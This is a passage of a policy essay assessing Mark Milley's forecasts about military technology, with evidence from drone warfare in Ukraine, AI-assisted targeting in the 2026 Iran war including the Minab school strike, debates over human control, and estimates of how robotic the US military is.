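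More modest comparisons are easier to defend. The Washington Times (2023) listed the change with the longbow, gunpowder, the repeating rifle and armoured vehicles. Andrew Krepinevich, whom Greenwood cites, counts ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. An eleventh would be a serious matter for the Pentagon even if it were not the biggest of them.

### The promise of the 1990s

Military thinkers have often announced a revolution too soon, or expected too much from one. Greenwood lists six inventions that Biddle thinks they overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Some of these changed war a great deal, but Biddle thinks people expected them to change it even more.

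The closest precedent for Milley's thesis is the "revolution in military affairs" that American officers and analysts expected after the Gulf War of 1991. Guided weapons and better information had helped defeat Iraq quickly, and many of these officers and analysts thought more of both would reduce the need for large armies. The Joint Staff adopted this view in 1996 in *Joint Vision 2010*, which predicted that technology would change the character of war by 2010. American forces would "achieve massed effects in other ways", striking from many directions with precise weapons instead of massing troops in one place. *Joint Vision 2010* called the goal "full spectrum dominance".

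Actual wars went less smoothly than expected. In 1999 fourteen NATO countries flew some 40,000 sorties over eleven weeks before the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević gave way, and Greenwood notes that the alliance also had to threaten a ground invasion. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents countered American firepower with home-made bombs, an old weapon that does not rely on satellites.

In his 2023 article, Milley quotes *Joint Vision 2010*, published in 1996, and concludes that "we cannot assume dominance in any domain". He similarly corrects a 2005 concept that assumed American forces could move freely. But he still wants small, scattered units to "mass effects", which is very close to the language of *Joint Vision 2010*.

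Milley can defend his thesis's resemblance to the ideas of the 1990s by pointing to a difference in who has the weapons. Planners then expected the United States to see and hit enemies who could not do the same to it, whereas Milley assumes that enemies can. The failures of the 1990s therefore support his warning that an advantage in technology will not last. They are stronger evidence against the hopeful parts of his programme, especially his belief that AI will let American commanders understand and decide faster than anyone else. His article also says that deterrence works when rational adversaries "view the United States as dominant". Wanting dominance is consistent with his warning, but he does not explain how to obtain it once everyone has sensors and guided weapons.

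### Too vague to guide anyone?

The journalist Spencer Ackerman has a different complaint, which would hold even if Milley were right about the change. In Forever Wars' *Mark Milley's Last Mistake*, he calls the July 2023 article "gibberish". Milley lists many new technologies but never says which matter most or what the military should achieve with them. His main answer to these changes is for the services to work more closely together, which Ackerman says they have been trying to do for at least 40 years and which remains unproven in a war between great powers. Ackerman also says an article about the future of war should have mentioned climate change. He wonders how the Navy will operate as ocean currents slow, and how rising seas will affect fighting on land.

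Ackerman is a hostile reader who thinks the United States should avoid the great-power war that Milley is preparing for. Milley's article does make choices about how to organise and fight, and some would upset people with an interest in the present arrangements. He prefers small, constantly moving units over large ones in fixed bases. He tells planners not to count on freedom of movement or on safety at home, and makes China the main standard for judging the force. He also proposes the Joint Futures organisation.

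Ackerman's criticism holds on what to buy and what to give up. Milley says that the services must "modernize or divest older systems" but names none that they should retire. He praises "ruthless prioritization" and then calls the choice between readiness now and modernisation later a false one, because the military must do both. Milley's best reply is that his new organisation would make such choices after experiments, and that a general has good reasons not to announce which weapons he considers useless. Yet the lack of priorities makes the article easy to agree with, since any service can read it as support for what it already wanted. On jointness, Milley could say that 40 years of effort have not fully achieved it. He has no answer on climate change, which the article does not mention.

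### Where Caine and Petraeus go further

On 16 September 2026 General Dan Caine, the current Chairman, told an Air Force audience that American formations would from now on be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time". According to Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, he named advances in AI and cyber capabilities as the main reason war is changing faster. Milley had based his argument on sensors and precision, with AI as an addition. Caine's example was the small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Some now use computer vision to keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

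Caine said that this gives small units "affordable precision", which is a problem for Biddle's theory. Spreading out protects soldiers from a shell because the shell falls on an area. A guided drone can follow one soldier, so spreading out only forces the enemy to find more people and use more drones. That was good protection when guided weapons were too expensive to use on one soldier, but it is weaker when they cost a few hundred dollars. Caine also said that a new Russian recruit arriving in certain parts of the front may live for only 20 to 30 minutes. That figure describes the worst places and perhaps the worst-prepared troops, so it is a poor guide to how a well-trained unit would fare.

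David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded in Iraq and Afghanistan and later directed the CIA, makes a larger claim. In *The UK can lead NATO in the war of the future*, a lecture he gave in the House of Lords on 1 September, Petraeus (2026) says he believes this generation is right to think its challenges unprecedented, though he grants that every generation is tempted to think so. The UK Defence Journal reported him as saying that remotely piloted systems now cause the overwhelming majority of Russian casualties. If so, counting casualties per shell now misses most Russian casualties.

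Petraeus expects the next step to be even bigger. Most drones today need a human pilot, so the number of trained pilots limits the size of an attack. Without pilots, the limit would be the number of drones a country can build and launch, and Petraeus says there is "no adequate defense" against the swarms that would follow. He told an interviewer that by 2030 militaries will have AI staff officers and the beginnings of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). The same article quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, as saying humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

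Petraeus also thinks the United States still lacks the "revolutionary new concept of warfare" it needs, according to the UK Defence Journal's report on the same lecture. Three years earlier, Milley had presented the Joint Warfighting Concept as the roadmap to the future. Petraeus, who helped rewrite American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006, calls the reforms of that time modest compared with what is needed now. In October he praised the new Autonomous Warfare Command but still wanted "urgent revolutionary institutional change", according to Military Times' *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (2026). Like Milley, he has explained the need for a new concept in more detail than the concept itself.

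### Could AI change the nature of war?

Some people who share Milley's view of technology doubt his assumption that war's character changes but its nature does not. James Mattis, then defence secretary, said in February 2018 that AI had made him question his old belief that war's nature never changes, though he had no answer yet. The defence scholar Frank Hoffman had just examined the question in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* He asked how autonomous weapons would affect the passion, chance and political reason that Clausewitz saw in war. Hoffman took the possibility of change seriously but concluded that war would remain violence for political ends, full of friction, however many machines took part.

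The case for a deeper change starts with speed. If two countries let machines defend a border, and each machine treated the other's response as an attack, the machines could exchange many strikes before either government decided to fight. The violence would have political consequences, but nobody would have chosen it for a political purpose. If machines did most of the fighting, fear would also have less influence at the front.

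In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan write that militaries must rethink "the fundamental nature of war". Much of what they discuss, such as doctrine, training and unit structure, is part of what Milley calls the character of war. But they also predict that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose. If that is true, the human control that Milley wants to preserve becomes a handicap, and a country under attack may not keep it for long.

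Milley's reply, from his 2023 speech, is that war is "a decision by humans to impose their political will". People would still decide to build the machines, deploy them and set their aims. This answer works as long as those decisions govern what the machines do, and it is weakest in the border example. Milley called war's nature immutable in 2023, but in December 2020 he had said only that it was "probably not going to change", according to The Hill's *The more war stays the same, the more it changes*.

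The front in Ukraine gives little reason to think that fear is disappearing. Salinas and LeVay predicted in 2025 that drones would remove fear from war, which astonished Greenwood. Their 2026 article describes drones as a constant psychological presence whose hum has become synonymous with modern combat.

### Hiding, skill and the first move

The first disagreement is about whether forces can still hide and mass. Biddle thinks they can hide well enough for the old methods to work. Petraeus thinks drones have effectively stopped armoured manoeuvre, according to RUSI's *The Future of War*. In CFR's *Autonomous Ukraine*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says "mass is back", by which he means millions of drones. In Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Eric Schmidt, Milley's co-author, calls this "precision mass", because armies no longer have to choose between firing a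 great deal and firing accurately.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the value of cheap mass partly through Lanchester's laws, equations from the First World War. Suppose that side A has *A* weapons, each destroying enemy weapons at rate *a*, and side B has *B* weapons with rate *b*. If every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*,

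and the sides are equal when *aA*² = *bB*². Numbers count twice over, so a side with twice as many weapons can match an enemy whose weapons are each four times as effective. That favours cheap drones. But if the targets hide, so that each side can only fire into an area, the condition becomes *aA* = *bB*, and twice the numbers make up for only twice the quality. How much mass is worth therefore depends on how well the other side can hide.

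Everyone in this debate agrees that technology needs skill to win wars, but they differ over which skill matters. Biddle expects good cover, dispersion and combined arms to take away most of a new weapon's effect. Milley, and even more so Petraeus, thinks the decisive skill is combining the new weapons in a new way of fighting, and that an army that only perfects its old methods will lose to one that has done this. Drones may look so powerful in Ukraine because both armies manoeuvre badly, so the war there cannot easily settle the disagreement.

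They also disagree about how long an early lead lasts. Petraeus and Flanagan write that the militaries that change first will win future wars. Greenwood expects rivals to copy a successful weapon or find a way around it, as the Viet Cong did when they dug 155 miles of tunnels to escape American air power. Milley wants an "enduring competitive advantage", although in his own example Germany's lead won campaigns and then ran out. In his Lords lecture, Petraeus came closer to Greenwood's view, saying that an army must learn, change and start again before its enemy catches up.

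A military that changes early can also make the wrong changes. Greenwood cites research by Kendrick Kuo on militaries that gave up skills they later needed. The US Air Force had concentrated on nuclear bombing before it needed to provide close air support in Korea, and the US Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield in the 1950s.

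## What the wars and programmes of 2022 to 2026 show

### Hiding and massing in Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest test so far of Milley's claim that forces will have few chances to hide, because both armies keep drones over the front day and night. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Their paper, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, draws on fieldwork with Ukrainian units. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones were destroying more than 80 per cent of targets. His government needs foreign money for drones, and it gives its units points for hits they can show on video. Any count that relies on video will favour drones because, unlike shells, they film their own attacks.

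Oryx volunteers count only vehicles they can identify in photographs and videos. By the end of 2025 they had listed more than 4,000 lost Russian tanks. That is a minimum, since some wrecks are never photographed or filmed. The images also often don't show which weapon did the damage.

The kill zone is soldiers' name for the strip where any moving vehicle is likely to be attacked. By late 2025, Ukrainian officers and visiting analysts commonly estimated that it extended 15 to 20 kilometres behind the front line. Nobody surveys it, and its size varies with the weather, the terrain and the number of drone pilots nearby.

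Russia's army has advanced very slowly in Ukraine. In *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives had moved between 15 and 70 metres a day. Even the faster rate is only about 25 kilometres a year. The figures depend somewhat on which offensives and starting dates they chose, but no reasonable choice would make the advance fast enough to count as a war of movement.

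Yet both sides in Ukraine have still achieved surprise. In August 2024 Ukraine secretly gathered several brigades opposite Russia's Kursk region and, according to its commander, took about 1,000 square kilometres in a week. In June 2025 its security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed. In March 2025 Russian soldiers crawled through a disused gas pipeline to get behind the Ukrainians at Sudzha, and that November others rode into Pokrovsk in fog that hid them from drones.

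Camouflage also still hides many targets from software. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian drone maker, Matviyuk, as saying that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He has little reason to understate what his products can do. The same article cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 on Maven, the American military's AI targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then, so Maven is probably more accurate now.

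The evidence supports Milley's careful wording but contradicts his claim that sensors can find anyone anywhere at any time. Forces can hide while they are still, or for long enough to strike first. Staying hidden is much harder once they move, and hardest for armoured columns. Kursk is also a problem for Petraeus's view, because vehicles broke through there, though against a thinly held border rather than the main defences.

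### Why the drones produced a stalemate

Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Even at these rates, ten drones would hit their targets two to four times and destroy perhaps one vehicle. That is close to the exchange Milley and Schmidt described, in which ten $500 drones stop one tank.

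Jamming causes many of the drone failures, and both sides have looked for ways around it. One is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind it, carrying a signal that jammers cannot block. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag on trees. Defenders have responded to drones of all kinds by hanging nets over roads, firing shotguns and ramming them with interceptor drones. None of these measures has worked for long, because the other side copies or adapts within months.

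Drones explain much of the stalemate because they find movement most easily, and an attacker has to move while a defender can sit in a cellar. If a few attackers get through, their food, ammunition and replacements must still cross the kill zone behind them. When both armies have drones, each finds it easier to stop the other's advance than to advance itself.

Skill still made a difference when the technology was roughly equal. In 2024 Russia set up Rubicon, a centre that gathers good pilots and sends them after Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone crews, which matter more than the infantry at the front. Its fibre-guided drones helped to cut the road supplying the Ukrainians in Kursk and to push them out in early 2025. Ukraine had similar drones but had not organised them in the same way. This case supports Milley more than Biddle, because Rubicon's skill lay in organising new weapons in a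 new way, which is the lesson Milley took from the 1930s. It had little to do with the cover and dispersion that Biddle emphasises, though he could still cite Rubicon as proof that how an army uses its weapons matters more than the weapons. Rubicon gave Russia only a local advantage, and the wider front barely moved.

### A fast start against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with far better sensors and aircraft than Iran had. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. By 11 March, American forces had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same article cites five people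 familiar with the issue who said both militaries were using Maven, which Palantir builds. These totals come from the militaries that did the bombing, and they measure how much was hit rather than how much of Iran's strength was destroyed.

Nine months later the war had not ended. Iran, now under Khamenei's son, was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor also relays an Axios report that in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, told Washington his target list "had been mostly exhausted". Iran could still hit back at that point.

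This fits well with Milley's narrower prediction that the advantage would come at the beginning of a conflict. His argument about cheap weapons also helps explain what followed. A country that has lost its large bases can still threaten shipping with small, mobile missiles and drones that are easy to replace, and the attacker has to stop nearly all of them before tanker captains will feel safe.

The war, however, is a poor test of whether AI gives a decisive lead. The United States could have battered Iran from the air without AI, much as it battered Iraq in 1991. Nobody outside the two militaries can say how many of the 13,000 targets analysts would have missed without AI, or how much longer the work would have taken. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official and a critic of how the military uses these systems, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale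 with military victory". Milley had argued that AI would speed up decisions, and in Iran it apparently sped up the choice of targets, but that did not settle whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Admiral Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead. Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157, including 123 children, and Iranian state media reported 168.

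The UN investigators concluded that the missile struck the school building it was aimed at, and they found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But its finding about the aim point matches what American officials have told reporters, that planners mistook the building for part of a military base.

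The building had once belonged to a naval site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had connected the tool to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Targeteers reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, using imagery that was seven years old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

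AI's part in this is still disputed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought the error was a common human one, unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Bloomberg's investigation in September added excessive trust in AI to the causes that an internal Pentagon inquiry had found, alongside old intelligence and late satellite images, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Petraeus, giving his opinion from outside the inquiry, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

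These accounts are compatible. A person failed to correct the database, Maven worked from the bad entry, and the people approving the strike may have trusted the result because it came from a system that usually worked. According to a letter published in July by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), the school was on a preselected list of targets. If so, planners had some time before the war to check it. This kind of error does not require AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked the wrong building and their databases did not show where the embassy was.

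The Pentagon knows whether Maven first put the school on the list or only left it there, how long anyone spent checking it, and who signed the order, but it has not released this information. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Cooper's headquarters has held it since, according to Egypt Independent.

### Whether people can keep up

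On 16 September 2026, the day Caine warned that American formations would be hunted by machines, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the witnesses' main concern was that human approval may not amount to control when AI recommends the targets and leaves less time to intervene. The commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists Feldstein and witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. The commission cannot write laws, and it heard this serious argument without testing it against the military's own account, since none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon.

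A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once. If 100 people each worked a 12-hour shift, each target could get 72 minutes of one person's time. With ten people, it could get about seven. Planners would have had much longer if they prepared the list in advance. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to check, and the Pentagon would have to publish its staffing and review times to settle the matter.

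Striking more targets leads to more mistakes even if each target is checked as well as before. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a campaign against 1,300 targets will hit 13 wrong places and one against 13,000 will hit 130. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Pentagon has been reducing the staff who do this checking. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that an inspector general found the Pentagon had begun to shut down its programme for reducing civilian harm, despite a law requiring it to keep one.

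Milley assured the public in 2023 that American policy kept humans in the decision-making loop. Ceder reports that a year later he told the Axios event that a human must always be in charge of lethal robots, because people have an ethical framework and technology has no morality. He could also imagine a robot making its own decisions, and asked whether that is "something the world wants."

The written rule was always looser than his description. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns against such weapons, says a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. In June President Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days and told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary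 barriers to deploying AI, while "maintaining rigorous oversight". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, responded with an amendment that would write the 2023 version of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted it, as Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports, though Kelly then voted against the whole defence bill.

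Even a strict rule of human approval might not have prevented the strike on the school. If Petraeus is right, someone approved the strike, and the policy Milley described was followed. Approval could have protected the children only if that person had better information than the machine, or the time and the duty to look for it. Fully autonomous attacks raise a different problem and may already be happening. The record of the September hearing includes a New York Times article from August whose headline describes a drone "guided entirely by A.I." that killed three Ukrainians.

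### Milley's dated forecasts

In June 2016 Milley predicted that by 2025 armies around the world would be "fundamentally and substantively different", according to The National Interest. He was right about the two armies at war in Ukraine. Both have built large drone forces, changed how infantry moves and made drone pilots some of their most valuable soldiers. Most other armies still had much the same brigades, tanks and career paths in 2025 as in 2016, and were studying Ukraine more than copying it. Milley also thought exoskeletons, powered frames that strengthen a soldier's body, would be "very very possible" on the battlefield within ten years. Armies have tested them, but none uses them widely in combat.

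Milley gave a more cautious forecast at a breakfast while he was Army chief, according to the Association of the US Army. He expected only modest improvements in the American army between 2020 and 2025, with "leap-forward" technologies reshaping it between 2025 and 2050. This was closer to what happened in the United States than his forecast of a transformed army by 2025, but having made both forecasts, he could claim success either way.

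In August 2021, Milley told a naval conference that 40 to 50 technologies would evolve very rapidly over the next 15 to 20 years and change the character of war. *Emerging Tech Will Change the Character of War* (Kreisher, 2021) lists unmanned systems, AI and 5G communications among his examples. The forecast period ends between 2036 and 2041. AI and drones have developed at least as fast as he suggested, but nobody will be able to judge the rest of the forecast without the full list of technologies and a definition of a mature technology.

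Milley predicted on a podcast in 2023 that robots would make up much of the world's armies, navies and air forces in 15 years (about 2038), perhaps sooner, according to South China Morning Post's *Top US general predicts much of world’s armies, navies and air forces*. Ukraine is moving in this direction quickly and most countries slowly, but "much" is too vague to prove the forecast wrong. His 2024 forecast is easier to test because it gives a number. He guessed that in ten to fifteen years "maybe 25% to a third of the U.S. military will be robotic".

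### How robotic is the American military now?

Milley did not say what he was taking a quarter or a third of, and the answer changes enormously with the measure.

The services have about 1.3 million people on active duty. A robot doesn't fill a soldier's post, so by a strict headcount the share is zero and will stay there. One could instead count every machine as a member of the force. If *R* is the number of robots, the lower forecast comes true when

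*R* / (*R* + 1.3 million) = 0.25,

which gives about 433,000 robots. A third would take 650,000. In November 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that the Army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. If it kept them all, robots would make up 43 per cent of the total and Milley's forecast would come true years early. But many of these drones fly once and explode, so counting them as members of the force is a little like counting shells.

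The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2012 that drones were already 31 per cent of American military aircraft. By that measure, Milley was predicting something that had happened 12 years before. Of the roughly 7,500 drones in that count, however, 5,346 were Ravens, small aircraft that soldiers launch by hand. FlightGlobal, a trade publisher, listed about 13,000 crewed American military aircraft for 2025. Assuming a round figure of 400 large drones, such as the Reaper and Gray Eagle, they would make up about 3 per cent of the combined total.

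The autonomous share of the US military is lower when measured by spending than by any other measure except the strict headcount. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, or 1.4 per cent of a budget of about $962 billion. The 2027 proposal is much larger, at $1.5 trillion according to Common Dreams. A quarter of that would be $375 billion, while even five times the 2026 request for autonomy would be $67 billion, less than 5 per cent of the proposed budget.

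| Measure | Robotic share |
|---|---|
| Active-duty posts | 0% |
| Robots counted alongside troops, if the Army buys and keeps a million drones | 43% |
| All aircraft including hand-launched drones, 2012 | 31% |
| Large drones as a share of large drones and crewed aircraft, about 2025 | about 3% |
| Autonomous systems in the 2026 budget request | 1.4% |

The drone share of large aircraft probably comes closest to what Milley had in mind, since he talked that same summer about an air force without pilots and a navy without sailors. For drones to reach a quarter of large aircraft by 2039 while today's crewed fleet stays in service, the services would need about 3,900 more large drones, or 300 a year. Retiring crewed aircraft would lower that number. The Air Force's best-known plan for drones that fly alongside its fighters has called for about 1,000.
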